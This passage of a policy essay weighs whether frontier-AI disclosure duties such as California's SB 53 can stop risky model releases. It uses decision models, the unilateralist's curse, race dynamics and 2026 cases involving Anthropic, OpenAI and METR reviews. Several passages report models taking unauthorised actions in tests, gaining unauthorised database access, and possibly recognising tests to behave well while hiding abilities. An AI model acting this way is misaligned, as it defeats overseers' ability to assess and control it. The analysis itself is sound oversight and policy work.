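|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion | Hold back |
| 2% | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | Release |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion | Release |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.2 billion | Hold back |

The cautious developer in the first row is the easiest case for the view that duties can restrain releases, but it proves little by itself. If the company already put the risk at 5%, it would have held back without the duty. If it put the risk at 2% until the legally required tests raised its estimate to 5%, the duty stopped the release.

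With no disclosure cost, this developer's break-even probability is 4%, because 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. Every $500 million of disclosure cost lowers that by one percentage point, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million lowers it by 0.002 points. A developer of this size has almost no reason to fear the fine, so the law has to rely on what the company learns and how other people react.

*H* is the company's own loss, so a disaster that did $500 billion of damage would count as only $50 billion if that was all the company stood to lose. *D* includes only costs that the company avoids by holding back. It excludes the salaries of the staff who write its safety framework, because the company pays them either way. Real boards don't have such exact numbers, but the rule shows that a channel has to change the gain, the probability, the loss or the cost of disclosure.

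### Discovery by the developer's own staff

A duty to assess and publish can raise *p* by making the company look for dangers it had missed. This is the shortest channel because it needs no outside reader and can finish before the release.

Disclosure can also help staff who already suspect a problem. Fung and colleagues note that because compulsory disclosure threatens a company's reputation, safety and environmental officers can use it to win support for changes they had urged without success. Suppose a tester wants two more weeks to examine Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. The request is easier to grant if the company must soon publish a summary of its assessment and doesn't want to publish a thin one.

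Only testing beyond what the developer already did counts as an effect of the law. The law also gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because the summary has to include only the dangers it has found, and the law sets no minimum depth of testing.

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build, and they call for independent assessors to examine the models too. But under many companies' terms of service, researchers who probed for safety flaws risked bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work.

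### Customers, investors and insurers

A bank may decide not to give a new model access to its accounts after reading that the model sometimes ignores instructions. If enough customers do the same, *B* falls. This channel resembles the restaurant grades, and it should work best where the customer is the one who would be harmed.

Catastrophic risks are different. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects her own stomach, but most victims of an epidemic that Heron helped to start would never have used Heron. *The efficacy of information policy*, a review of the book *Full Disclosure*, quotes the book's description of disclosure as relying on "thousands of individual choices" to establish acceptable levels of risk. Most people at risk from Heron have no such choice. Bommasani and colleagues similarly contrast AI with seat belts, noting that drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling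 up but individuals cannot opt out of a widely deployed model's effects on society.

A dangerous ability may even attract customers. A model that excels at finding software flaws is worth more to the teams who repair them, so a frank report of the danger also advertises the model to those teams.

Investors have more money at stake than most customers, and a prospectus gives them more to read. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

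Companies have good reason to make such lists long, because an investor who loses money can sue over a risk that the prospectus left out but will struggle to sue over one that it mentioned. Investors learn from the resulting list that almost anything might go wrong, but get little help in judging whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. The list is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

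Investors who are alarmed by a disclosure could refuse to buy shares, or buy them and try to change the company's course. Neither threat looks strong at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares and that the company has $131 billion on hand. In his reading, Anthropic also rules out slowing down unilaterally and tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. People who buy shares on that basis may well want faster releases.

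Insurers could in principle do better than either group, since their business is assessing other people's risks. An insurer could charge more to cover a model without outside testing, or refuse to cover it, and the developer would face that decision before the release. But SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance, and a company with Anthropic's cash can do without it for all but the largest losses. Insurers also normally set prices using a long record of past claims, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Their own losses stop at the policy limit, however bad the catastrophe is.

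### Whether silence gives a developer away

Economists have a reason to expect developers to reveal what they know even without a law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that firms with good news will disclose it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose each developer privately knows its model's safety score, scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and any developer can prove its score at no cost. If all developers stay silent, buyers assume each model scores the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Buyers can now infer that the remaining silent developers score no higher than 50 and assume an average of 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only developers that score zero have nothing to gain from publishing.

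Before there was a disclosure law, buyers evidently did not punish AI developers enough for withholding information to make them disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about how they reduced those risks. If pressure from buyers were enough, a disclosure law would be almost redundant.

One reason is that risk estimates are hard to prove. The theorem assumes that a firm can stay silent but cannot lie. A buyer can check a seller's claim about a sack of flour by weighing it, but nobody can directly check a developer's estimate that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster. SB 53 tolerates sincere mistakes, and the summaries it requires need not include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, so readers may be unable to tell a wrong estimate from a right one.

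Publishing a full account of a dangerous ability can also reveal trade secrets or help someone exploit it. In the example, if publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, every developer that scores below 20 stays silent. A developer with exactly 20 would be left with 10 after publishing, which is the average score that buyers assume for silent developers. Buyers can then no longer tell a mediocre model from a terrible one. SB 53 causes a similar problem by allowing redactions, because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides dangerous instructions or something that may merely embarrass the developer.

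Buyers must also know that the developer has a test result to disclose. Suppose half the developers have never tested their models and buyers cannot tell which half. A developer that got a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one that never tested. On the same scale of 0 to 100, developers now withhold every score below about 41. A legal duty to test would stop them from passing as untested. This is a good argument for having process duties alongside transparency duties, and perhaps the most useful implication of the theorem here.

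Finally, someone has to notice what a report leaves out. Fung and colleagues report that most patients ignore published hospital ratings and keep asking their doctors and friends. Ordinary customers probably won't notice when an AI safety report lacks a test for biological weapons, but more attentive readers, such as rival laboratories and specialist journalists, will. SB 53 makes gaps easier for these specialists to spot by listing the subjects that a framework must cover, though a developer can still fill a gap with a vague paragraph.

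### Employees who leave or speak out

Employees can supply details that a vague report leaves out, because they understand the tests and know what the company decided after seeing the results. Good AI researchers can also find other work far more easily than the factory workers whom hazard labels failed to help, so a company that depends on these researchers has to consider that they might quit.

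Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

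If Marks is right, ignorance among their leaders is not why these companies keep going. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. On this account, information reaches people who can interpret it, but the last step fails because stopping seems worse to them than continuing.

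David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in early October and made his case in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports, and argued that the stakes of the inevitable failures were growing with the technology. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

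It is hard to show that either resignation changed a release. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests. But those steps came before Coxon resigned, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released. OpenAI did shelve a launch in the week Robinson's essay appeared, but Constantin attributes that to the model's failure in the company's own safety tests.

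SB 53 had little visible part in this. The act's whistleblower rules protect reports to officials and superiors, whereas Coxon posted on X and Robinson wrote for a magazine, both after deciding to leave. A legal right to warn officials may have made them bolder, but neither man's public statements, as reported, relied on that right.

Speaking out from the inside carries more risk. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the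 problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not given details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three fear that the company's handling of their dismissal has already discouraged open disagreement. That could happen whichever account is true, because colleagues act on what they think happened. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among those to whom an employee may safely report a danger, so a researcher who works with an evaluator every day has less protection when reporting a danger to them than when writing to the attorney general.

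Departures can also make the next release more likely. If the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average, and the company's own estimate of the risk may fall.

### Courts

A published assessment can raise *H* by giving future plaintiffs evidence. If Heron's makers had written that it might help someone make a pathogen, victims of an attack could more easily show that the company knew of the risk. The invented developer from earlier puts the risk at 3%. With a potential loss of $50 billion, it expects to lose $1.5 billion and releases the model. If its lawyers warn that the published record raises the potential loss to $70 billion, the expected loss is $2.1 billion and it withholds the model.

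Good records can also lower *H*. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to expose companies with poor safety practices to lawsuits and to shield those that can show good ones. That incentive is sensible if courts can tell the difference. But the threat of lawsuits also gives legal departments a reason to keep alarming sentences out of documents, which would stop the process at its first step.

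The history of tobacco shows how slowly lawsuits can restrain an industry. Research linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and by 1954 the manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The main settlement came in 1998 and cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Litigation also exposed their internal research, but by then the harm had gone on for more than four decades. A disclosure law could have shortened the wait by making the companies publish what they knew, but people would still have had to be injured before they could claim damages.

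SB 53's own penalties do not include an order to halt a release, so its effect on *H* depends on how much a developer fears a judgment that would come years later, after a disaster the developer thinks is unlikely.

### Legislators, and the rules that come later

Disclosure may matter most for what legislators learn from it. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal" goal. They argue that knowing what developers do about safety helps a government decide whether it needs further measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

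Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) developed the argument a year later in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which a government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence while they continue to release models, and by helping public bodies check it. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want better evaluation of models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

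Mortgage lending offers a precedent. American banks have had to publish data about their lending since 1975, and the data showed that discrimination was common. Fung and colleagues credit these disclosures with helping to bring about stronger regulation. Regulators also came to use the data when deciding whether to approve bank mergers, so a bank with a poor record risked losing its merger. Disclosure succeeded here partly because regulators had the power to refuse.

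The evidence has to be reliable to be useful, but much of what California collects comes from the companies that a stricter law would restrict. A series of unremarkable reports could mean either that the models are safe or that the reports are poor. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours disclosure over prior approval, warns that routine filings could meet the formal requirements while obscuring the real risks, and that this failure could push legislators towards more restrictive regulation. Bommasani and colleagues propose that independent assessors check the companies' claims, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

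Legislation can also take years. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues say that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A legislature that learns from such events must pass a new statute to restrict the next model, and the developer remains free to release the current one while legislators debate.

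## Why a developer that trusts its own model may release it anyway

Disclosure most influences a developer that already has doubts. The invented developers in the last section put the chance of disaster at between 2% and 5%, high enough that bad publicity or a new test result could change their decision. Sceptics of disclosure laws worry about a developer that puts it far lower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", but a confident developer will not see anything wrong.

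The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous release will come from a developer that thinks its model is safe enough.
2. A law that leaves the decision with the developer can stop the release only by changing the developer's judgement or by bringing outside pressure to bear on it.
3. The developer's judgement leans towards release, and current tests cannot settle whether the model is safe.
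4. Outside pressure is too weak to stop the release, or comes too late.

The argument proves the strongest form of the prohibition thesis only if all four always hold. If they usually but not always hold, it supports the weaker form.

### Who makes the dangerous release

A developer that expects a disaster has a selfish reason to hold its model back, because it would share in the losses. Dangerous releases therefore come mostly from developers that underestimate the danger, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate it.

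The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Any of them can publish alone, so if each acts on their own judgement, one scientist who wrongly decides to publish is enough to make it public, however cautious the others are. This can happen even when everyone is careful and means well, because the person who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, and that estimate is the most likely to be too favourable.

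Suppose five developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one misjudges its model and releases it is about 41%. With ten equally careful developers, the chance of such a release rises to about 65%.

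Real developers hire from one another, train on similar data and use many of the same tests, so their errors are not independent. The table compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle row, all five developers rely on the same test half the time, so they are right or wrong together, and they err independently the rest of the time.

| How the errors are related | At least one of five errs | A majority errs | All five err |
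|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make a wrong release less likely, but they also leave fewer rivals to object to one. A developer that wrongly trusts its model will usually have four rivals that disagree if errors are independent, and none if errors are always shared.

The first row contains a good argument for disclosure. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' conclusions. If the five developers went along with the majority, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to less than 1%. They can do this only if they can read each other's assessments. But no current law makes a developer defer to its rivals, and a confident developer can always reply that its rivals tested a different model.

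The unilateralist's curse also supports licensing. An authority with the same 10% chance of error as each developer would wrongly approve the dangerous model only 10% of the time, because one decision would replace five. This works only if the authority has power over all five developers. Multiple vetoes create the opposite problem. If five regulators each had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block it 41% of the time.

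Some dangerous releases come from developers that never looked for the danger, so the premise is too strong. A duty to test helps prevent those releases. But as it prevents more of them, a larger share of the remaining dangerous releases will come from developers that tested their models and were satisfied with the results.

### Rules a company sets for its later self

If the developer keeps the decision, a duty works, almost by definition, through the developer's judgement or through outside pressure. (An order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 overrides the developer, but it comes from a different kind of law.) The exception is a firm limit in a safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. A company can write the limit before it knows which model the limit will stop, so the outcome depends on the judgement it made before it had a finished product to sell.

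In its safety framework, which it calls a scaling policy, Anthropic once committed to stop training any AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

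Some firm commitments remain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy, lists protections that Anthropic promises to keep regardless of what its competitors do, including filters and access controls for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. But when AI begins to automate AI research, the policy commits the company only to pursuing the relevant goals on a public list of plans.

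A developer can loosen a rule in good faith, because staff who are convinced that a model is safe will think a rule that forbids its release is badly drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment, expects laboratories to modify a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. Advance promises therefore restrain a developer best when changing them is slow or embarrassing, and SB 53 makes changing them only somewhat embarrassing.

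### Biased judgement and blunt tests

Developers have a large financial stake in whether they judge a model safe. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. The company's share prospectus names who can pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

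Such pressures can matter even when nobody lies. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

A company can also be wrong about whether its own safeguards are running. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for the next eleven months those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations. So when Anthropic assessed the risk in February 2026, it was trusting a safeguard that was partly switched off. It later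 downgraded that verdict. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have exposed the mistake, because the fault was outside the model.

This case also shows that a company can report bad news about itself, even though bias makes it more likely to err in one direction. Anthropic published the failure, and the same August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' reading of the document for security specialists, points out that the rating went from "very low" to "low".

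Tests could correct a biased judgement if they were good enough at distinguishing dangerous releases from harmless ones. The hypothetical developer from the last section stood to gain $2 billion from a release and lose $50 billion in a disaster, so it would hold back if it thought the chance of disaster was above 4%. Suppose it is confident and initially puts that chance at 0.5%. A bad test result will raise its estimate above 4% only if that result is at least about eight times as likely for a release that would end in disaster as for a harmless one.

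Now suppose a disastrous model has a 30% chance of failing a test and a harmless one has a 5% chance, so a disastrous model is six times as likely to fail. After a failed test, the confident developer raises its estimate that the model is disastrous from 0.5% to 2.9%, and still releases it. A more doubtful developer that starts at 2% moves to 11% on the same result and holds back. Passing the test should reassure neither of them much, since it lowers the confident developer's estimate only from 0.5% to 0.37%.

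Current tests may well be this blunt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives the same result as a safe one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

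Whether inconclusive tests favour release, though, depends on who has the burden of proof. In the same month, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI had put the burden of proof on itself, so its doubts counted against release. A process duty could put the same burden on every developer, which would probably do more good than requiring more tests.

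### What outside pressure would have to cost

If the confident developer's own judgement doesn't stop it from releasing the model, outsiders have to. Under the decision rule from the last section, at a 0.5% chance of disaster, the developer expects to lose 0.005 × $50 billion, or $0.25 billion. It gains $2 billion from release, so disclosure has to cost it more than $1.75 billion before it will hold back. The table compares the maximum fines with that amount.

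| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of the $1.75 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.06% |
| New York (amended) or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.17% |
| New York's first text, later violation | $30 million | 1.7% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 17% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 117% |

The last row uses a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. At that rate, the company takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine roughly every eight minutes. Only the European fine is large enough, and only against a company of that size. For such a company, $2 billion would be a modest gain from a major release. All these fines also punish violations, so a developer that has done its tests, published its summary and believes the result does not expect to pay any of them.

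Lawsuits also do less to deter a developer that thinks disaster very unlikely, because it will discount even a ruinous penalty. If a court could double the developer's loss in a disaster to $100 billion, its expected loss would rise only to $0.5 billion. The potential loss would have to reach $400 billion before the threat of a lawsuit alone stopped the release.

Customers and staff could do more. A company with $68 billion in yearly revenue would lose $1.75 billion if its sales fell by 2.6%, and a few large clients could cause a drop of that size. Outside pressure can therefore be strong enough to deter a release when the danger is an ordinary one that worries customers, such as a model that deletes files. It is more likely to be too weak for epidemics and other harms that fall mainly on strangers. In either case, the pressure can prevent a release only if the developer foresees the loss,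 and a developer that believes its model is safe will probably expect its customers to come to agree.

### When developers can see how close their rivals are

Disclosure can also push a developer towards release, because its rivals read what it publishes. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explores this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

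In the model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. In the harshest version of the model, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

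Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.3. The trailing team loses nothing by cutting safety, so it cuts its safety level to zero. To stay in front, the leader can then set its own safety level no higher than 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one example, there are two teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. The average risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows neither capability gains only a slightly better chance of winning by giving up some safety, but a team that can see its rival close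 behind knows exactly how much caution would lose it the race.

If this model is right, lawmakers should be wary of making developers reveal how far ahead they are, but it gives no reason to keep incidents or safeguards secret. In practice, the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a developer that announces its AI system has crossed a threshold for dangerous hacking ability warns the public but also reveals its progress to rivals.

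The model leaves out agreements between developers, which also depend on information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's position that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. None of them would keep to such an agreement for long without a way to check on the others. So even if disclosure raises the risk while developers are racing, it may be essential once they try to stop.

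The teams in the model also know the risks they are taking, unlike a confident developer. But a worried developer can also decide to release. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 5% but believes that, if it holds back, a rival will soon release a model with a 4.5% chance. Holding back then reduces the overall risk by only half a percentage point. If a disaster would harm the company equally whoever caused it, its calculation is the same as that of a developer that puts the risk at 0.5%. No published test result will change its mind, because it already accepts that its AI is dangerous.

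### Anthropic's August report and its outside reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly reached different conclusions about whether to slow down. On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July, in which it argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later OpenAI paused some of its own model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

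The two companies were judging different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that either was wrong. Anthropic's report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to offer to outsiders. The dispute was about whether development and internal use could safely continue.

Outsiders soon scrutinized one part of Anthropic's case. The company's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research leaves less time to study each model before the next one. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

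In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just under two, but that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the independent evaluator, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate, so a ban on misleading statements, such as the one in SB 53, would probably not apply to it.

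METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The conclusion on this risk in Anthropic's February report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support it. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. Anthropic has since updated the threshold to one based on acceleration, which answers that objection, though Anthropic may have made the change for its own reasons.

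METR had much better access for the August report. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though METR did not test the unreleased models itself. METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

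METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning, so Anthropic may have been wrong to conclude that they hadn't.

Outside readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious concern under the race model. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy at Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,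 accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. The evidence had reached people who could interpret it, but not customers, legislators or anyone else who could penalize the company.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said in a new filing that it had met the threshold. In its safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had written that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the company based the filing's claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

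There is little evidence that METR changed Anthropic's mind. The company already thought in August that it might be past the threshold, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also made the announcement in a securities filing, where the threat of investor lawsuits gave it another reason to be blunt. Most likely, outside review, perhaps together with securities law, brought Anthropic's public statements closer to what its staff already believed.

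Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It released Mythos 5.2 despite METR's findings, and reaching the threshold required it to work on its safety goals but not to pause. Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). METR had measured that pace, but Amodei had been calling on the whole industry to slow down since September, so he may have decided to pause independently of METR's findings.

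Whatever the cause, a company that saw no need to pause in August did pause in November, though no law forbade it to continue. This counts against the view that only a prohibition can stop a confident developer. It is much weaker support for legal duties, because METR was involved at the company's invitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes outside review of its risk reports as an aim. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and lighter review of that section of the August report, disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. In the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a company could withdraw without the public learning of it. A developer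 could have used any of these arrangements to avoid an unwelcome verdict.

The timing also supports the sceptics. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the cut-off date for the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had newer ones.

### When the confident developer is right

Most confident developers are probably right about most of their models. Companies have released many models since 2022, and none has led to an epidemic. Fears have also proved excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

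Outsiders can also be wrong, by worrying either too much or too little. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The company had been more worried about this than its reviewers were.

A rule that stops developers who are confident their models are safe will also stop some who are right. Suppose developers want to release 100 models they consider safe, but two are dangerous. A licensing authority has a 90% chance of refusing each dangerous model and a 20% chance of refusing each safe one. On average, it blocks 1.8 dangerous models and 19.6 safe ones, or about eleven safe models for every dangerous one.

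That may still be worthwhile. If each safe model would have been worth $2 billion to society, the wrong refusals cost $39 billion. The correct refusals save $900 billion if each dangerous model would have done $500 billion of damage. If each would have done only $10 billion, they save $18 billion, and society would have done better without the authority. The benefits and costs are equal at about $22 billion of damage per dangerous model. That threshold would be lower if the authority delayed safe models for a few months instead of keeping them off the market for good.

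Under California's SB 53, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion of damage. On these invented figures, a licence would be worth its cost for a model that might start an epidemic, but not for every model that could cause damage at that threshold.

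## What disclosure and planning duties have achieved in other industries

Other industries have had disclosure and planning duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects on what companies do. They usually compare companies subject to a duty with similar companies that are not, before and after the duty began. If injuries fall by 20% in the first group and by 9% in the second, researchers attribute only the difference of 11 percentage points to the duty.

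### Toxic chemicals

Since the late 1980s, American factories that release more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report the quantities to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. As *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* points out, the law neither required companies to cut emissions nor fined them for what they released. By the agency's count, releases fell about 43% in the first eleven years.

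The first figures came out in June 1989, and *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value that day, after allowing for the general movement of share prices. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. The fall in share prices may have prompted these cuts, but these companies may also have had the most to fear from campaigners and regulators. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that German companies also lost value when a European register published their emissions, although Germany already regulated pollution strictly.

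It is much harder to show that disclosure caused the 43% fall. Researchers have no earlier trend to compare it with, because nobody had kept national figures before, and no unaffected group, because factories across the country began reporting at the same time. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, matched the inventory to census records for petroleum refineries and concluded that part of the fall may have been a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants.

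The neighbours of these factories may have paid little attention. By one estimate, even a large drop in reported releases raised nearby house prices by no more than 0.5%. Sanders, however, found that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory added new data.

### Mines and water suppliers

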